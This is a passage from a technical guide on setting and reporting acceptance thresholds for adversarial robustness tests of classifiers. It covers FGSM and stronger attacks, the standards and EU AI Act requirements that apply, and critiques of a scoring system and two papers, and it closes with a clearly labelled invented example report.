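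The result is very sensitive to the attack rate. If 20 inputs per 1,000 are attacks, the floor rises to 84.5%. Raff and colleagues recommend carefully checking a random sample of live predictions to set an upper bound on the rate. If 300 such checks find no attack, and the checkers would have recognised one, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The rate may rise later, because an attacker who finds a successful input can reuse it. The calculation also requires the model's accuracy under the attacks that people will really use, which accuracy under FGSM may overstate.

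#### Attacker access

FGSM requires the model's gradients, and therefore full access to the model. Raff and colleagues consider attacks with full access impractical against most companies, since anyone who gained that access would usually have easier ways to cause harm. They make exceptions for stolen models and for products that customers run on their own computers. In one of their cases, people reverse-engineered an antivirus product and disguised malware by inserting text that the product associated with harmless files. They regard attacks with partial access as realistic, and cite a study in which such attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full access.

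This conflicts with the advice of Carlini and colleagues to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. Both positions can inform a threshold. If attackers have limited access, we can expect fewer attacks to succeed and perhaps accept a lower minimum accuracy under full-access attacks. But limited access doesn't justify reporting accuracy under a weak attack as robustness, because the restrictions could fail while the model stays the same. Carlini and colleagues also accept that when attacks are very unlikely and errors under attack do little harm, any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable.

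#### What comparable models achieve

Published results show whether a floor is feasible. The leading CIFAR-10 model in the RobustBench list has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, so an 80% floor on the same test would reject every model listed. The published figures must use the same attack, norm and budget as the acceptance test. A floor copied from AutoAttack results and applied to FGSM would be too easy to pass, because FGSM finds fewer errors. Results from comparable models can't show that a given level of robust accuracy is safe. If the best available model falls short of what the application needs, the right decision is to restrict its use or not deploy it.

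### Weak classes and critical errors

A model's average accuracy can meet the threshold while its accuracy on one class is far below it. In *WAT* (2023), a model trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20 steps of PGD, but only 23% on its worst class. *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) reports an adversarially trained CIFAR-100 model with 0% accuracy on one class.

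In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found accuracy gaps between classes even when every class had the same number of training images, and adversarial training tended to widen them. They point out that an attacker can target the weakest class, which in autonomous driving might be "human".

A floor for every class solves this but needs far more data. Suppose a model has 80% accuracy under attack in each of ten classes, and each class has a floor of 70%. With 100 images per class, the pass rule requires 78 correct answers. The model has a 74% chance of reaching 78 in any one class, but only about a 5% chance of doing so in all ten. With 1,000 images per class, it would almost certainly pass. Requiring every class to pass doesn't inflate the false-pass rate as repeated attempts do, because a model that fails one class fails the whole test. If the data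 can't support ten floors, the tester can set floors only for the classes where errors do the most harm.

Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where the defender may care about malicious files that pass as harmless but not about harmless files flagged as malicious. The tester then measures the share of malicious files that the attack gets past the detector. Showing with 95% confidence that this share is below 2% requires at least 149 malicious files and no successful attacks, since 0.98¹⁴⁹ is just under 5%.

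With more than two classes, the test should use a targeted version of FGSM that aims for the critical error. If the dangerous mistake is classifying a pedestrian as "empty road", ordinary FGSM may change the prediction to "cyclist" instead, so its results would understate how many dangerous mistakes an attacker could cause on purpose. Targeted FGSM lowers the loss on "empty road", which makes it a more relevant test.

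### Training against the attack used in the test

An acceptance threshold gives developers a reason to train against the attack used in the test. The collapsed ResNet-18 described earlier, with 86.7% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under PGD, would pass a 70% threshold with only 200 test images, and a larger test set would make the pass look more certain.

The developer should therefore disclose the attacks used in training, and the acceptance test should include different ones. Angioni and colleagues, for example, trained with a randomised form of FGSM to save time but measured robustness with a version of APGD. At least one test attack should work without gradients. It also helps if the tester, and not the developer, chooses some of the attacks and keeps the test images private.

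### Fixing the test in advance

Someone who can choose the settings after seeing the results can often find a combination that passes. Model A has 77% accuracy at ε = 4/255 and 63% at ε = 8/255, so with a floor of 70% it passes at the smaller ε and fails at the larger one. The EU AI Act already requires developers to test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to their purpose, according to the European Commission's *Article 9* page.

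For an adversarial test, the plan should fix at least:

- the exact model, including preprocessing;
- the norm, ε and its units;
- every attack, with its code version, loss, steps and restarts;
- the test images and how the tester will select them;
- the measure, the floor, the confidence level and the number of attempts.

The plan should still allow new attacks. If someone later finds a stronger attack within the same threat model, its adversarial examples are as valid as those from the original test. Adding the attack can make a passing model fail, but the developer can't use it to make a failing model pass.

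## Thresholds found in standards, law and tools

Standards and laws mostly let developers choose the measure and threshold. The explicit pass values below come from a software library and a single-author scoring system, and both have serious faults.

### Technical standards

The standard closest in subject to an FGSM test is IEEE 3129-2023, which covers robustness testing of image recognition services. The official summary, IEEE's *Standard for Robustness Testing and Evaluation* (2023), describes test specifications with a set of indicators for common corruptions and adversarial attacks, but doesn't name FGSM or any specific measure and gives no pass value. OECD's catalogue entry, *IEEE 3129-2023*, adds that the standard specifies "robustness requirements", again without a number. A developer's claim to have tested a model to this standard is therefore hard to interpret without the indicators,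 settings and results.

Customers usually reach such a service through an interface that returns only predictions, so in practice only the provider can run FGSM on it directly. A companion standard for language services, IEEE 3168-2024, defines robustness metrics and how to calculate them. Its summary gives examples of attacks that change characters, words or sentences. Text can't shift by a small ε as pixels can, so an FGSM threshold for images has no direct counterpart for text.

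ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is a technical report that provides background on assessing the robustness of neural networks but sets no requirements. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance "under any circumstances", which is much broader than resistance to small perturbations. Its chapters on workflow and statistical methods mention adversarial examples but not FGSM, and give no pass value. Goals and metrics depend on the organisation and the situation.

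The report's measures for classifiers include accuracy and many others. To test robustness with one of them, the tester computes it on a reference dataset and again on data that represent the changed conditions. The system counts as robust if the drop is "sufficiently low". This is the maximum-drop rule from the previous section, but with no number specified. For an FGSM test, the tester also has to compute new altered images for each model. Reusing one set for every model would measure how well the attack transfers between models, which was DEEPSEC's mistake.

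The report's workflow starts with stating robustness goals and ends with a decision. After a failed test, the team returns to an earlier step and may add goals, change the metrics or plan new tests. This makes sense during development, but in an acceptance test it would let a developer replace a metric the model failed with one it passes. A change of metric should therefore count as a new attempt.

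The second part of the series, ISO/IEC 24029-2, covers formal methods, which prove properties of a network instead of testing it on examples, so it is relevant to certified accuracy and not to accuracy under FGSM. It is a methodology, so the user must decide which property to prove and for which inputs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, which classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Under this taxonomy, FGSM is an evasion attack by an attacker with full knowledge of the model. The taxonomy gives testers a shared vocabulary for describing a threat model, but it isn't an acceptance test and doesn't set a pass value.

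### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding, but it doesn't set a numeric threshold either. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Developers must declare the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The article mentions adversarial examples, but it doesn't name FGSM or specify a measure of accuracy under attack.

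The Act treats adversarial examples as a cybersecurity problem. Article 15 discusses how to achieve robustness in its paragraph on resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and covers adversarial examples in the next paragraph, alongside data poisoning. Under the Act, an FGSM result is therefore mainly evidence about cybersecurity, even though machine-learning papers call it a robustness result.

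Article 15 requires measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks. Restricting access to a model or detecting suspicious inputs could count as such a measure, so low accuracy under FGSM isn't automatically a breach, and high accuracy doesn't prove compliance. Article 9 requires developers to test against thresholds defined in advance, but neither article sets their values.

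The standards meant to support the Act could still set a numerical threshold. Article 15 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is a legal analysis intended to inform that work, as well as the harmonised standards and Commission guidelines then in development. A developer who follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so developers should check for a published one before fixing a threshold under the Act.

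Developers now have longer to do this, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the duties for many high-risk systems. The National Law Review reports that the date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit assessment and employment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS.

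### A software default

The aprender-core source file *Adversarial Robustness Testing*, part of a machine-learning library for the programming language Rust, sets a default FGSM budget of ε = 0.1 and a default maximum accuracy drop of 5 percentage points. A model with 95% accuracy passes if its accuracy falls to 91% under attack and fails if it falls to 89%. The code includes no justification for either default.

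The default ε of 0.1 has no units, so its meaning depends on how the data is scaled. For pixel values from 0 to 1, it is 25.5/255, which is more than three times the usual CIFAR-10 budget but a third of the MNIST budget. For a table of standardised columns, it is a tenth of a standard deviation.

The 5-point limit can also favour less robust models. Gomes's results at 8/255 show this, although that budget is smaller than the library's default. Only two of the eight models in the earlier table lost 5 points or less under FGSM. These were the collapsed network and the one trained at 16/255, and neither had any measurable robustness. The most robust published defence in the table lost 20 points under FGSM and would have failed.

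aprender-core treats a rise in accuracy as a drop of zero, which hides a symptom of label leaking. Its attack function also lacks clipping to the valid input range and treats a zero gradient as positive. If the gradient vanishes, every feature moves up by ε instead of staying where it is. Accuracy under attack may then differ from clean accuracy, so the usual sign of a vanished gradient is missing.

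The library's default ε for PGD is 0.03, less than a third of its ε for FGSM. Accuracy may therefore be higher under PGD than under FGSM simply because PGD is allowed smaller changes.

The built-in FGSM test is a placeholder that doesn't run a model. It always returns 95% accuracy before the attack and 92% after it, so under the default limit it passes at any ε. The PGD placeholder always returns 88% after the attack and fails. Until a developer connects a model to the attack code, a pass on the FGSM test isn't evidence about any model.

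### The Security Posture Score

The Security Posture Score combines FGSM with three other tests to produce a deployment verdict for clinical prediction models. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) used the score to test whether AI agents could carry out such an audit. The score comes from a companion preprint, also written by Eniolade alone, which has had no independent peer review. Eniolade says that practitioners, compliance professionals and researchers helped choose the score's weights, but that the framework still needs independent validation.

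#### How the score works

The FGSM part measures performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of positive cases the model detects against the share of negative cases it wrongly flags, at every decision threshold. The area equals the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 if every positive case ranks below every negative one.

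Each component runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meant to be better.

| Component | Weight | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM resistance | 35% | 1 − fall in AUROC under FGSM |
| Membership inference resistance | 25% | 1 − 2 × (attack accuracy − 0.5) |
| Calibration | 20% | 1 − 12 × expected calibration error |
| Boundary resistance | 20% | average number of steps to the boundary / 100 |

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular patient's record was in the training data. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The boundary test moves each correctly classified patient's record towards the nearest example of the other class, in steps of 0.05, until the prediction changes or 100 steps have passed.

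The total is the weighted sum multiplied by 100. A total of 80 or more gives the verdict "PRODUCTION", 65 to just under 80 gives "CONDITIONAL", and anything lower gives "NOT RECOMMENDED". Eniolade reports these reference scores for six models, three that classify breast tumours and three that predict deaths among intensive-care patients.

| Data and model | FGSM | Membership | Calibration | Boundary | Total |
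|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, logistic regression | 0.004 | 0.991 | 0.622 | 0.974 | 56.84 |
| Breast cancer, random forest | 0.521 | 1.000 | 0.399 | 1.000 | 71.21 |
| Breast cancer, hardened XGBoost | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.544 | 0.999 | 90.41 |
| Intensive care, logistic regression | 0.767 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.232 | 55.60 |
| Intensive care, random forest | 0.324 | 1.000 | 0.748 | 0.416 | 59.60 |
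| Intensive care, hardened XGBoost | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.446 | 0.440 | 77.71 |

XGBoost is a method for building boosted decision trees. The hardened versions trained on FGSM examples as well as ordinary ones.

#### The perfect FGSM component

The hardened breast-cancer model is rated "PRODUCTION" with 90.41 points, 35 of which come from a perfect score on the FGSM component. If it scored zero on that component, its total would be 55.41, which is below the lowest passing band and below the undefended logistic regression's 56.84.

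XGBoost has no usable gradients, so the audit computes FGSM perturbations with a surrogate, a logistic regression fitted to 30% of the training data. Eniolade acknowledges that the test can't show whether the perfect component score means the model resists the attack or the surrogate found no useful direction, which would make the perturbations effectively noise. Elsewhere in the paper, however, Eniolade treats the same result as confirmation that the defence works against this attack.

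Eniolade suggests reporting the surrogate's AUROC on clean data in future versions. That would reveal a very poor surrogate, but it probably wouldn't be enough for the breast-cancer data. All three breast-cancer models have a clean AUROC above 0.99, and a surrogate that matches the trees on clean cases may still miss their weaknesses. An attack that uses only the trees' own predictions would be a better check.

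Label leaking is another possible explanation. In a logistic regression, the sign of the loss gradient depends only on the weights and the true label, so FGSM moves every malignant case by the same vector and every benign case by the opposite vector. A model trained on such examples could learn this pattern.

The perturbation size would make this especially easy. Eniolade applies ε = 0.15 to the raw breast-cancer features. The average area of a tumour's cell nuclei is typically several hundred in the dataset's units, while their smoothness is around 0.1. A step of 0.15 barely changes the area, but it can more than double the smoothness or make it negative. One split in a decision tree could then separate cases that moved up from cases that moved down. This would require the training examples to come from a similar surrogate, and Eniolade doesn't test for it.

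The boundary component has a similar problem with units. One hundred steps of 0.05 cover a distance of 5, which is less than 1% of a typical area value. The near-perfect boundary scores of all three breast-cancer models may therefore reflect the scale of the data more than the models' resistance. On the standardised intensive-care data, no model scores above 0.44.

Standardising the data doesn't make one ε suitable for every feature. The intensive-care models use eight features, including age and sex, and the audit instructions call for changing each one by ε = 0.05. If heart rate has a standard deviation of 18 beats per minute, this changes it by 0.9 beats per minute, which is a very small attack. The same step gives sex a value that no real patient has.

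#### What the formula allows

The formula would be flawed even if every component were measured correctly. A model with no FGSM resistance and perfect scores on the other components scores 65 in total, the minimum for "CONDITIONAL". Any one of the other components can fail completely with even less effect on the verdict.

| Component at zero, others perfect | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM resistance | 65 | CONDITIONAL |
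| Membership inference resistance | 75 | CONDITIONAL |
| Calibration | 80 | PRODUCTION |
| Boundary resistance | 80 | PRODUCTION |

In the second row, an attacker can tell perfectly which of the tested patients were in the training data.

The FGSM component also doesn't behave as the paper describes. According to Eniolade, a model whose AUROC falls from 1.0 to 0.5 scores near zero. The formula gives

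1 − (1.0 − 0.5) = 0.5

With perfect scores on the other components, that model would score 82.5 in total and receive the verdict "PRODUCTION", although FGSM has reduced it to guessing. According to the paper's appendix, such a model has no meaningful security margin. The hardened breast-cancer model would still score about 73 if an attack reduced it to guessing.

A model scores near zero only if it does much worse than guessing. The undefended breast-cancer model scored 0.004, which means that FGSM lowered its AUROC by 0.996 and so reversed its ranking almost completely.

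A formula that matches the description would measure how much of the model's advantage over guessing survives:

(AUROC under attack − 0.5) / (clean AUROC − 0.5)

with negative results set to zero. A fall from 1.0 to 0.5 then gives 0, and a fall from 0.8 to 0.65 gives 0.5. The total for a model reduced to guessing would be at most 65. That is still "CONDITIONAL", so correcting the component doesn't solve the problem with the weights.

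The score also has no component for clean performance, so a model that cannot tell patients apart can score 100. One example is a model that ignores its input and gives every patient the same probability, equal to the share of positive cases in the test set. Its AUROC is 0.5 with or without an attack, so its FGSM component is 1. Its output reveals nothing about who was in the training data, its calibration error is zero, and its prediction never changes during the boundary walk.

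#### Precision near the verdict boundaries

The audit computes AUROC on 100 test points. If 10 of 100 intensive-care patients died and the AUROC is 0.8, its standard error is about 0.09, or about 3 points of the total. That is larger than the 2.29 points by which the hardened intensive-care model falls below "PRODUCTION", and the verdict rule does not account for sampling error.

Differences between implementations can matter too. Eniolade graded an AI agent's submitted total as correct if it was within 5 points of the reference. For this model, a total of 82 would count as correct even though it changes the verdict.

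Two of the three agents reproduced the reference scores within the permitted error in all 18 of their runs, which is good evidence that the instructions are clear. Because every run used the same formula and surrogate method, this agreement isn't evidence that the score measures security. One run by the third agent, GPT-4o, had four acceptable component scores but a total of 34.84 instead of about 56.84. A reader who has the component scores can catch such an error by recalculating the total.

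The same score name can also refer to different calculations. MichaelEnny's software notes in *healthsec-mcp*, from the account that also hosts Eniolade's audit code, describe another Security Posture Score, and totals from the two versions aren't comparable. This one combines the worst AUROC drop across all attacks with threat coverage, access control, audit logs and compliance, using adjustable weights. Using the worst drop is better than relying on FGSM alone, but a good compliance score can still offset a large drop.

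### Weighted totals and separate minimums

In a weighted total, a good result on one component can offset a bad result on another. That is reasonable if the components measure interchangeable harms on a common scale, as in the earlier calculation that converted successful attacks into ordinary errors. The Security Posture Score has no such scale. Accurate probabilities don't help a patient whose classification an attacker has changed, and resistance to FGSM doesn't protect anyone's privacy.

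With separate minimums, the model has to meet every requirement. The ISO/IEC report describes statistical robustness in a similar way, as one or more thresholds that need to hold. An illustrative rule for a clinical model could require all of the following:

- clean AUROC of at least 0.90;
- AUROC of at least 0.80 under the worst of several attacks;
- expected calibration error of at most 0.05;
- membership inference accuracy of at most 55%.

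The constant model fails the first requirement, and a model that FGSM reduces to guessing fails the second. Each limit is in its own units, so a clinician or privacy specialist can challenge it without working out what a rescaled score means.

Setting a separate minimum for each component works better than raising the pass mark for the total. To guarantee at least 0.7 on every component of the Security Posture Score, the pass mark would have to be 94, because a component with a 20% weight lowers the total by only 6 points when it falls from 1 to 0.7. A model with 0.9 on every component would then fail with a total of 90, even though it would pass separate minimums of 0.7.

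Requiring at least 0.5 on every component would change the results for Eniolade's models. Only one of the six, the hardened breast-cancer model, would pass. The random forest for breast cancer, rated "CONDITIONAL" with 71.21 points, would fail on calibration. The hardened intensive-care model, with 77.71 points, would fail on both calibration and boundary resistance.

As that pass also shows, separate minimums stop a high score on one component from offsetting a low score on another, but they don't help when a component measures the wrong thing. A perfect FGSM score meets any minimum, even if the attack used an uninformative surrogate. The rule must therefore also require evidence that each attack works, such as the earlier check on a deliberately vulnerable model.

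Separate minimums also have disadvantages. A model at 0.49 fails and one at 0.51 passes, even if the difference is only sampling error. As with floors for individual classes, each additional minimum requires more test data. A weighted total avoids some of these problems and is convenient for ranking models or tracking progress. A developer can apply the minimums first, then use the total to choose among the models that pass.

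## Writing the report, with a worked example

A reader who sees only "61% accuracy under FGSM" can't repeat the test or interpret the number. The table lists what a report should contain and why.

| What to state | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, including preprocessing | A later version may behave differently |
| Training method, including any attack used in it | A model can learn to defeat one particular attack |
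| Test data, sample size and how the tester chose the sample | They determine which inputs the result represents, and how precisely |
| What the attacker wants, knows and can do | The result applies only to that attacker |
| Norm, ε, its units and the input range | The same number can mean very different changes |
| Loss and label used for the gradient | Both can change the direction of the step |
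| Attack code, library versions and numerical precision | Default settings differ between libraries |
| Stronger attacks, with steps, step sizes and restarts | They show how hard the tester tried to find errors |
| Clean accuracy, and accuracy under each attack | Without the first, nobody can tell what the attack changed |
| Results for each training seed | A mean can hide a model that failed |
| Confidence intervals | Small differences may be chance |
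| Sanity checks, including any that failed | A broken attack also produces high accuracy |
| Threshold, and the date someone fixed it | The date shows that nobody chose the value after seeing the results |

Carlini and colleagues also want testers to explain how they chose the attack settings, so that readers can see how far the attack was adapted to the defence. They prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of similar attacks. If the report compares the model with older defences, it should use the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each. For example, if a defence was published with an accuracy of 99% and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the report should use 80%.

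Readers can use the code to resolve questions that the text leaves open. Carlini and colleagues recommend releasing the trained model that the tester evaluated, along with a one-line command that classifies a single input with the full defence running.

### An invented report

Everything in this example, including the results, is invented. A company trained a classifier to sort photographs of waste by material into ten classes. It repeated the training to get three versions, changing only the random seed.

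| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Sorter 2.3, models 1, 2 and 3 (one per seed); ResNet-18; 64 × 64 colour images; normalisation is the first layer |
| Training | 30 epochs on FGSM examples at ε = 8/255, with a random start and a step of 10/255 |
| Test data | 10,000 photographs, chosen at random from the 2025 archive, one per object, none used in training or tuning |
| Attacker | Wants any wrong label; has full access to the model |
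| Budgets | L∞, ε = 4/255 and 8/255, on pixel values from 0 to 1 |
| FGSM | One step from the original image; cross-entropy loss; true label; 32-bit arithmetic |
| PGD | 100 steps of ε/4; 10 random starts; loss based on the gap between raw scores |
| AutoAttack | Standard version, all four parts |
| Software | Attack code and a list of library versions, in the project repository under the tag sorter-2.3-test |
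| Scoring | An image counts as correct only if the model is right before the attack and after every restart |
| Threshold | 50% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, fixed on 2 March 2026, a week before the first attack |
| Pass rule | Each model passes with 5,107 or more correct images and fails with 4,893 or fewer; anything between is inconclusive, and the company won't deploy that model |
| Rule for the training method | Accepted only if all three models pass |

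The figure of 5,107 comes from dividing a 5% false-pass rate among the three models, since the company might deploy any of them.

| Accuracy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 83.1% | 82.6% | 85.0% |
| FGSM, 4/255 | 72.4% | 71.8% | 47.5% |
| PGD, 4/255 | 70.3% | 69.5% | 5.2% |
| AutoAttack, 4/255 | 68.7% | 67.6% | 1.1% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 61.0% | 60.2% | 78.4% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 54.9% | 53.7% | 0.0% |
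| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 52.3% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| 95% interval for the last row | 51.3% to 53.3% | 49.6% to 51.6% | 0.00% to 0.04% |
| Verdict | Passes | Inconclusive | Fails |

Note printed under the table: *Model 3 has the highest accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 and no accuracy under PGD. Its FGSM figure is not evidence of robustness. The training method is not accepted.*

The tester ran these checks:

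- At ε = 0, accuracy equalled clean accuracy for all three models.
- The largest pixel change was 4 brightness steps at the smaller budget and 8 at the larger one.
- The same FGSM code lowered an undefended ResNet-18 from 91.2% to 7.5% at 8/255.
- Doubling the PGD steps changed the result for at most one of 1,000 randomly chosen images.
- With ε = 1, PGD left no image correctly classified.
- Model 3 failed one check, because its accuracy under FGSM rose from 47.5% to 78.4% as ε doubled.

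### What the verdict depends on

If the 50% floor had applied to FGSM at 8/255, all three models would have passed and model 3 would have ranked first. Averaging over seeds would have made the problem harder to see. The mean accuracy under FGSM at 8/255 is 66.5%, which is higher than either working model achieved. The mean under AutoAttack is 34.3%, which is not close to the accuracy of any of the three models.

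The FGSM results at the smaller budget are already enough to reject model 3, because they show that its true robust accuracy at 8/255 is at most 47.5% on these images. A report that gave only the 8/255 result would have left out this upper bound.

Model 2 scored above the floor, but not by enough to rule out chance. It classified 5,060 images correctly, 47 fewer than it needed to pass. The plan specified what to do in that case, so nobody had to argue about it afterwards.

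The company can deploy model 1, but it can't drop model 3 from the report and present the training method as reliable. Any model it trains later needs its own test. Three runs are far too few to estimate how often this training fails. With one failure in three, the exact 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 1% to 91%.

### Wording the claims

All the supported claims below are about the invented model 1.

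| Supported | Unsupported | Problem with the second version |
|---|---|---|
| "61% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255" | "Robust to adversarial attacks" | The test used one attack at one budget |
| "True robust accuracy on these images is at most 52.3%" | "52.3% robust" | It turns an upper bound into an estimate |
| "FGSM fooled the model on 26.6% of the images it first classified correctly" | "FGSM succeeds 39% of the time" | The 39% includes errors made before the attack |
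| "AutoAttack found no error on 5,230 images" | "5,230 images have no adversarial examples" | A failed attack isn't a proof |
| "Model 1 met the 50% floor under AutoAttack" | "Our training produces robust models" | Another model trained the same way collapsed |

"61% robust accuracy" is also best avoided, because some readers will follow HEART's usage and others will take it to mean true robust accuracy.

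"Model 3 is the most accurate under FGSM at 8/255" is true but can mislead, because a reader would probably take it as a recommendation. The PGD result belongs in the same sentence.

A report can hedge less about a model's failures than about its successes. For example, it can state as fact that "at 8/255, an attacker can make model 3 misclassify all 10,000 test images", because the tester has a misclassified version of each one.

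### Two published evaluations

Two recent papers illustrate how published evaluations compare with the list, though two are too few to show how common any omission is. Both study attacks rather than decide whether to accept a model, so their lack of a threshold isn't a fault.

Zarras et al. (2025), in *Testing the limits*, ran FGSM and three other attacks on five kinds of network, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Podder and Ghosh, in *Impact of White-Box Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared FGSM with five other attacks, using the same three datasets plus CIFAR-100.

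| Item | Zarras et al. | Podder and Ghosh |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Architectures, no version | Architectures, no version |
| Training | Batch size; optimisers only in general terms | 5 epochs; text and tables disagree on the optimiser |
| Attack used in training | None, since they tested no defences | None described |
| Test data | Datasets, but not the number of images attacked | Datasets, but not the number of images attacked |
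| Attacker's access | Full | Full |
| FGSM budget | ε = 0.2; input range clear only for MNIST | ε = 0.1, later 0.01; input range not given |
| Norm for FGSM | Implied by the formula | Not stated |
| Loss and label | True label; cross-entropy mentioned only for training | Cross-entropy; label for the attack not stated |
| Software | Libraries without versions | Libraries without versions |
| Clean accuracy | Given | Measured but not printed |
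| Stronger attacks | Three, with most settings | Five, without settings |
| Results per run | Means of five runs | One figure per test |
| Intervals | None | None |
| Sanity checks | None | None |
| Threshold and date | None | None |

#### Settings that change the comparison

Zarras et al. may report their attack settings, which matter a great deal, partly because of peer review. According to PeerJ's *Review History* (2025), a reviewer of the first revision noted that the hyperparameters were missing, and the published version contains them.

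If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the FGSM budget of 0.2 is 51/255, over six times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. PGD had a budget of 0.1, and its 40 steps of 0.001 could move a pixel by at most 0.04 from the starting point. On MNIST, LeNet (a small convolutional network) lost 11 percentage points under FGSM and 1 under PGD. With equal budgets, a larger loss under FGSM would suggest a broken attack or masked gradients. Here the settings are enough to explain it, so the comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger. Zarras et al. acknowledge that they didn't tune the PGD step size for each model.

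They ran every attack five times, and a reviewer praised this for making the results more credible. But they don't say what changed between runs, and repeating FGSM on the same model and images adds no information. They also mention standard deviations, but their tables of attack results don't include any.

The paper rates MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, as more robust to FGSM than LeNet. It also reports clean accuracy, so readers can check this conclusion. Subtracting the reported drops from clean accuracy gives each network's accuracy under attack, and those results are more mixed.

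| Accuracy under FGSM | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 80% | 39% | 19% |
| MobileNetV2 | 88% | 19% | 15% |

MobileNetV2 lost only 3 points on CIFAR-10, but its clean accuracy was 18%, not far above guessing. The reported figures also contain an error. LeNet has a clean accuracy of 91% on MNIST and loses 93 points under DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and subtracting one from the other gives an accuracy below zero. The 91% may be the mistake, because the paper's baseline table also gives LeNet a misclassification rate of 6%, which would mean a clean accuracy of 94%.

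#### Results without a baseline

Podder and Ghosh report 10% accuracy under FGSM on MNIST. Without the clean accuracy, readers can't tell how much of the error came from the attack. They also report that new settings raised accuracy under FGSM on Fashion-MNIST from 19% to 59.7%. But the new settings include ε = 0.01, a tenth of the value they give for the original attack, so much of the gain may come from a weaker attack.

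Some of Podder and Ghosh's tables contain errors that a check before publication could have caught. One accuracy is 1.24, although accuracy can't exceed 1. The results for different numbers of classes exactly match those for different numbers of neurons, which suggests that someone copied one set over the other. Two rows with identical settings have losses of 3.08 and 2.75. If these rows are repeated runs, chance could explain several of the differences that Podder and Ghosh attribute to the model's design.

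One paper's MNIST results don't support its conclusion that FGSM tests offer "a reliable indication" of how a network might respond to other attacks. Accuracy was 10% under FGSM, 1.35% under PGD and 97.7% under the Carlini–Wagner attack. That last attack searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, and it should fool an undefended network on nearly every image. The 97.7% is probably due to a failed attack or a misprint, but readers can't tell which without the attack's settings.
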